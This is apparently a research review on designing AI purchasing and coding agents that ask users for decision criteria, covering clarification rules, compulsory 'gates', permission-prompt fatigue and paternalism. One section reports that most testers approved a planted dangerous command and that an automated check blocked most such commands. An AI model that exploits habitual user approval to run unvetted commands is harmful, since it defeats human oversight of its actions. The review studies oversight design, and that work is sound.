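Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report based on the wrong criterion would waste 40 minutes of the buyer's time, and that answering a question would take 2 minutes and remove the risk. If *p* is the chance that the model has the wrong criterion, it should ask when 40*p* is greater than 2λ, where λ is the weight given to the time spent answering. With λ at 1, the model asks when *p* is above 5 per cent. A developer who wants fewer interruptions might set λ at 5, which raises the threshold to 25 per cent. At either setting, a model that mistakenly puts *p* at 3 per cent starts the search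 without asking.

The rule therefore depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty and on a weight that the buyer may never see. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight is unknown and may differ between people. They also discuss the objection that users want quick results with little effort, and concede that convenience and paternalism are in tension. They haven't trained a model this way, but they tried two existing methods on a few realistic examples. One often produced finished work too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions.

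### Whether more capable models will make gates unnecessary

If a model could reliably infer the buyer's criteria, both the question and the gate would seem a waste of time. Newer models have improved at related skills. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, the newest models scored far higher on asking than most older ones, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked more than the other agents.

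But greater capability doesn't always make a model better at judging when to ask. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning improved models' code without leading them to ask more questions about ambiguous requirements. The paper suggests reasoning mainly helps a model after it has settled on an interpretation. In Stoisser and colleagues' column tasks, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong column 63 per cent of the time when it couldn't ask, slightly more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (59 per cent).

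No model could have done reliably well on those tasks without asking, because the researchers had designed both columns to be plausible. Some of the buyer's criteria also can't be inferred without asking. For example, a model can't tell from facts about hinges or suppliers whether this owner would pay more to lower the risk of stopping the bench.

A model with access to the workshop's records could do better. It might infer that delays matter because the owner has twice paid extra for express delivery. But more information about a person doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each simulated user's profile, completion fell by 2.7 percentage points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 on action tasks, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Expert users were more satisfied with the longer answers they received. The profiles described age, income and habits, which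 may have little bearing on a particular task, and years of real purchases could be much more informative.

Inferring what a buyer wants should work best for repeated choices with a stable pattern, such as reordering screws, and for technical criteria on which specialists agree. Requiring the buyer to choose first adds little in those cases. It is more useful when the choice is new, when past behaviour is inconsistent, or when the buyer hasn't yet decided and so has no settled preference for even a perfect model to infer.

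### Code requires the choice and the model helps with it

A designer can combine the two methods by having the harness require a choice and letting the model help the user make it. None of the experiments above tested this combination, but it would avoid several of the failures they showed.

In the hinge case, the buyer writes "reliable delivery" in the form, and the AI asks whether a delivery that is one day late would stop work at the bench. When the buyer mentions having two days' stock, the AI suggests "no delivery more than two days late". The search begins once the buyer accepts or changes that wording.

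If the model doesn't ask, the search stays blocked, even if the buyer mentions a noon deadline or the conversation is already 100 turns long. If the model answers its own question, the answer is only a suggestion that the buyer still has to confirm.

When the request already contains clear criteria, the model can copy them into the form for the buyer to confirm with one click. The buyer then doesn't have to answer the same questions again, but may start confirming automatically. For small repeat orders, the designer could skip the confirmation and reuse the buyer's last confirmed criteria until the product or the supplier changes.

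## Relying on users' own discipline, with and without a gate

The hinge buyer can also choose the criteria alone, before opening the agent. Records of what people type into chatbots and coding agents suggest roughly how many users do this when nothing requires it.

### How often people set criteria unprompted

In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) sorted 962 prompts by what the person had contributed before the AI replied. The prompts came from 105 students in a first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney, where students could use AI as long as they recorded it in a journal that didn't count towards their marks.

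| What the student's prompt did | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Passed on a task and added nothing | 15.8% |
| Asked a general factual or how-to question | 25.1% |
| Asked for one component, such as a formula or a screen | 17.9% |
| Asked for something and set the constraints it had to meet | 5.3% |
| Supplied an error or other evidence from the student's own system and asked for a diagnosis | 12.4% |
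| Set out alternatives or "what if" conditions to explore | 23.6% |

Setting constraints comes closest to what the buyer's form requires, because the constraints had to come from the student's own project and give some basis for judging the output. Students who only pasted in the marking criteria were counted in the first row, however long their prompts were. The course had taught students at several points to give the AI explicit success criteria, but few prompts included them.

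The true share of prompts that set constraints is probably higher than 5.3 per cent. A second coder checked 261 of the prompts and classified 29 as setting constraints that the first coder had classified as exploring alternatives. If the second coder's reading held for all the prompts, the share would be about 16 per cent. The coders also judged each prompt by itself, so a constraint that a student stated once and relied on for the rest of the conversation counted only once.

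Shakiba and Chaffey suspect that the students lacked knowledge more than willingness. To set a useful constraint, a student has to know what a good result looks like, and beginners were still learning that. We can't tell from the prompts which students lacked the knowledge and which didn't bother. The difference matters because resolving to be more disciplined won't help a hinge buyer who has never heard that hinges sag.

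How much each student contributed also varied a great deal from one prompt to the next. Among the 27 who kept journals most regularly, differences between students explained only 32 per cent of the total variation. A developer therefore can't easily divide users into disciplined and careless ones.

Chatbot users in general aren't much more explicit. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Only 30 per cent included instructions on how Claude should work with the user, such as a request to challenge the user's assumptions. When a conversation produced a document, a program or something similar, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were slightly less likely to check facts or point out missing context. They may have checked the work outside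 the conversations studied.

#### Evidence that users keep the main decisions

The evidence from coding agents is more favourable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, including what to do and what would count as done, and about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. This roughly fits Kim and colleagues' finding that users do most of the goal-shaping in chat conversations.

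Like theirs, the figure may miss standards that the agent applied without mentioning them. It also combines decisions about what counts as done with other planning decisions, so users may have made far fewer than 70 per cent of the decisions about criteria.

Sessions by people whom the model rated as novices ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those rated intermediate or higher. The expertise rating depended partly on how precisely people framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify, so the result may partly mean that people who specify more get more of what they want. The comparison controlled for the type and value of the task, but it shows only a correlation.

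### Who skips a step that is optional

A tool can offer optional help with setting criteria. This respects the user's time, but many people ignore optional steps.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave each of 85 people, mostly students, one of four AI assistants for learning a concept and solving a coin-weighing puzzle. One assistant offered short quizzes built on counterarguments. On average, it presented about 2.5 quizzes per task, and people answered about 0.8. Another had buttons for a hint and for the full solution, and the median number of clicks on each was zero.

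The assistant with the unused buttons still produced the best results on the puzzle, significantly better than an ordinary chatbot. It withheld the final answer and steered people towards the next step whether or not they clicked anything. The assistants differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of this default, but it fits the idea that what a tool does automatically affects more people than what it offers on request.

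People may skip optional steps because they think they don't need them. Participants given the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher scored their explanations an average of 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. Similarly, a buyer who feels sure about what "better" means has little reason to open an optional form.

#### The person who most needed the step

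In an extreme case, described in *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas, first in its normal form and then with three obstacles in turn. The tool hid every second word, revealed the text slowly, or gave its ideas as cryptic metaphors.

One product designer copied the normal output word for word, a habit the obstacles were meant to interrupt. She rejected all three obstacles and said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." Another designer already scanned AI text for keywords and never copied whole ideas, so she hardly noticed the missing words. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need such obstacles are the least likely to accept them.

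Six people are too few to establish a general rule, and a reasonable person might object to text with half the words missing. A form with questions about what the workshop needs is much less irritating. Still, the case shows a weakness in any optional gate, because a buyer who tends to accept whatever the agent recommends may be the first to switch it off.

#### Effortful thinking, confidence and expertise

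Psychologists use the term need for cognition for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that even compulsory steps help most when people score high on this trait, as Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021. De Jong and others found a similar pattern in 2025. They also found that people engaged with the step when they felt able to reason about the task themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

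This is a problem for the hinge form. An experienced purchaser would engage with it but may already have the criteria in mind, while a newcomer, who could learn most from it, may feel unqualified and accept whatever it suggests. De Jong argues that withholding AI suggestions may help novices develop their own reasoning, but that experts who can already judge the advice may find the delay tedious. Novices choosing criteria probably need some help in addition to the delay, such as the suggestions after a first attempt described in an earlier section.

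#### People who declined the help

People can also hold back from using AI when a tool gives them a reason to. In *Nonslop*, Edwards and Togelius (2026) built a browser game in which players answered writing prompts while a language model suggested the next word. In the game's story, the AI ruled humanity and players were forbidden to use its words. Using a suggested word triggered screen effects and added to a visible tally. In the harder version, the game rejected the word.

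The 74 players made no attempt to use a suggested word in 73.8 per cent of 214 responses. Edwards and Togelius suggest that people accept AI text in ordinary writing tools partly because the interface makes accepting it normal. If so, a tool might encourage people to set their own criteria by presenting this as the expected first step, without blocking those who skip it.

But the game is weak evidence for office work. Most answers were short and had no consequences, and the suggestions came from a very small model, so players lost little by refusing them. More than half of the people who tried to play couldn't load the game. Players tried to use suggested words far more often when they had to explain something (0.79 attempts per response) than when they wrote creatively (0.12). Comparing suppliers is more like explaining than creative writing, so the buyer would probably find the AI's help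 harder to refuse.

### A gate needs discipline too

A gate ensures that users enter something, but they still decide how much thought to put into it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short answers with chatbots that imposed six different obstacles. One obstacle required prompts of at least 20 words and rejected obvious repetition. One participant got past it with strings of single letters, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. A third complained of writing "things for the sake of writing things". Other participants used the requirement to develop their own points.

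#### Approving commands by habit

The largest body of evidence on clicking through prompts comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report the same problem in the coding tool Cursor, where people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

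Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives better evidence: a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

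The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is unsurprising for a question that people answer dozens of times a day.

Experienced users may instead supervise by letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report, reports that newer users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. This approach works for visible mistakes, such as an edit to the wrong file, but less well for an unstated criterion, because an agent that compares only prices looks competent throughout, even if the user cares about more than price.

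#### Why choosing a criterion is different

Users answer yes-or-no permission prompts a hundred times a day, and "yes" is nearly always the right answer. A buyer chooses a criterion only once per purchase, no single criterion suits everyone, and a blank field requires the buyer to type an answer rather than approve one.

Claude Code users treat rarer and larger decisions differently. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often than commands, and the figures can't separate the two explanations. Either would suggest that stopping to ask users about the direction of the work is more useful than stopping again to ask about a command.

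Much of the difference disappears if the form is already filled in, because pressing "Continue" below "price 50, punctuality 50" is almost the same as approving a routine command. Nobody seems to have measured how often people click through such forms, so the permission figures are a reason to design them carefully but can't predict how people would use them.

### How many stops to place

Jo and colleagues' rule for when a model should ask weighs the risk of a wrong criterion against the user's time. A similar rule can help a designer decide where to place stops, but it also has to allow for users who click through them. A stop pays when

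a × q × L > c,

where *a* is the chance that the user attends to the stop and corrects a wrong default, *q* is the chance that the default is wrong for them, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of stopping.

In an illustrative version of the hinge purchase, there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent's default criterion doesn't suit the workshop (*q* = 0.3), a report based on the wrong criterion wastes 120 minutes (*L* = 120), and the form takes 3 minutes (*c* = 3). The result depends on how attentive the buyer is.

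| Chance of attending and correcting (*a*) | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 minutes | 15 minutes gained |
| 0.17 | 6.1 minutes | 3.1 minutes gained |
| 0.05 | 1.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes lost |

The break-even point is 3 ÷ (0.3 × 120), or about 0.08, so the form is worthwhile if the buyer would catch at least one wrong default in twelve. The two lower values of *a* match the testers' results early and late in a session, but the testers caught dangerous commands rather than unsuitable criteria, so the match is only a rough guide.

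The cost of a stop matters most on small tasks. In Chen and Gero's experiment, people took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a short answer with an ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word rule and its limit on the length of replies added 3.41 minutes. If the only aim were to save time, that step could never pay, because redoing the whole answer would have been quicker. (It did make people feel that the writing was more their own.)

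#### Why extra stops can make things worse

The rule treats each stop separately, but every additional stop may lower *a* for the others. Suppose the agent also asks permission before each of ten searches. Each question takes 5 seconds, and each search has a 2 per cent chance of being a mistake that would waste 10 minutes. With *a* at 0.5, each question saves an average of 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1 minutes, or 6 seconds. The net gain is 1 second per question, or 10 seconds for all ten.

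Suppose that clicking through those questions makes the buyer a little less attentive, so that *a* for the next criteria form falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The expected saving from that form then falls from 18 minutes to 14.4, a loss of 3.6 minutes compared with the 10 seconds gained from the questions. A tool should therefore have few stops and put them where a wrong choice would affect the most work, usually before the first search.

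#### What the rule leaves out

The user may also replace a good default with a bad criterion. If *e* is the chance of that when the default was right, the expected saving falls by (1 − q) × e × L. With *e* at 0.05, this is 0.7 × 0.05 × 120 = 4.2 minutes, which reduces the attentive buyer's saving from 18 minutes to 13.8. For a newcomer who knows much less about hinges than the agent does, *e* could be high enough to cancel the benefit.

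The rule also leaves out the value an owner may place on deciding personally and the harm to others, such as a supplier or job applicant whom the wrong criterion excludes.

De Jong worries that, over time, people who reflect only when software prompts them may lose the habit, and then have neither the prompts nor the habit when they change tools. Kewenig and colleagues' participants kept some of the benefit after the panels disappeared, but the experiment covered only one session. It is unknown whether months of filling in forms would strengthen or weaken the buyer's own discipline.

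### Whether a compulsory choice is paternalistic

A paternalistic rule burdens or restricts people for their own good without their agreement. A form that the buyer can't skip seems to qualify. The buyer is an adult who may already know what they want, or may prefer to risk a mediocre hinge supplier to save time. De Jong notes that such steps assume people need support to think critically, an assumption that can be false for experienced professionals and even undermine them.

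The objection is strong when only the user would bear the loss, but much weaker when other people would. A town council that requires its buyers to record criteria before comparing bids protects bidders and taxpayers, even if the rule doesn't improve the buyers' reasoning. A workshop owner who requires the same of an employee is deciding how to spend the workshop's money.

For people who are spending their own time and money, a designer can reduce the burden in three main ways.

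#### Gates that users set for themselves

If the buyer knows from experience that they get careless late in the week, they could switch on a gate for any purchase above a certain price. This is no more paternalistic than setting an alarm clock. When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many wanted to turn particular obstacles on and off depending on the task. OpenAI's study mode, which takes ChatGPT users through a problem step by step instead of just answering, shows that some developers expect demand for this.

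A busy user can switch off a self-set gate at the moment it would help. Changes to the setting could take effect only from the next purchase, so the buyer would stay in charge but couldn't skip the gate for the current one. Kocaballi and colleagues want people to be able to opt out because they may otherwise abandon the tool, but acknowledge that an easy exit can defeat the purpose. A self-set gate also does nothing for someone like the designer who wanted her ideas immediately, since she would never turn it on, and respecting her choice means accepting that result.

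#### Saved criteria

People don't need to make the same decision every time. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests that people write a short "collaboration preamble" for important conversations, saying how they want the model to behave and what it should flag. A buyer could write down their criteria in the same way. As plain text, the criteria would only be a conversational instruction, but the harness could store them in the record that the gate checks.

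Saved criteria resemble a "don't ask again" setting, except that the buyer once thought about what they contain. They become outdated when circumstances change, for instance if the workshop rents a storeroom and can now cope with a late delivery. The harness could show the saved criteria at the top of each report, with the date the buyer last changed them. This takes a second to read and doesn't stop the work.

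#### Lighter stops for experts

An experienced purchaser could get a single line to fill in, while a newcomer gets questions and examples. De Jong points out that software has to assess people's competence before it can adapt to it, which takes some control away from them. The software could also assess them wrongly, because expertise depends on the task. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and so counts as an expert at that task.

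A buyer who knows hinges well may know nothing about varnish, so it would be simpler to offer short and long versions of the form and let the buyer choose for each purchase. Overconfident newcomers would sometimes pick the short version, but they would still have to name a criterion.

### What users, employers and developers should decide

When the consequences fall mainly on users, they should decide whether to have a gate. They know best how much a wrong answer would harm them and how careful they are likely to be.

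When an organisation bears the consequences of mistakes or owes other people equal treatment, the employer has a claim to decide whether staff must use a gate. But an employer who adds a gate also has to allow time for it. De Jong observes that productivity targets leave little room for reflection, and that rival tools without the extra steps put pressure on organisations to switch. If the workshop's owner asks for considered criteria but also wants ten supplier comparisons before lunch, the buyer will learn to type "price" without thinking about the criteria.

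Developers are the least able to judge any single purchase, because they don't know the workshop or how a late delivery would affect it. But their default settings apply to everyone who never changes them. They should therefore build the gate, make it easy to adjust, and leave the criteria to the people who will use the result. Claude Code already divides control over approvals in roughly this way. Anthropic sets the default, an organisation's administrators can set a different one or disable auto mode, and users can otherwise switch modes themselves.

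Developers can also supply the evidence that the others need by logging how often people change a suggested criterion and how long they look at the form. If nearly everyone accepts the suggestion within two seconds, either the suggestions are good or people aren't reading them. To find out which, a developer could adapt the permission experiment by recruiting willing testers, putting a plainly unsuitable criterion on the form, and counting how many of them change it.
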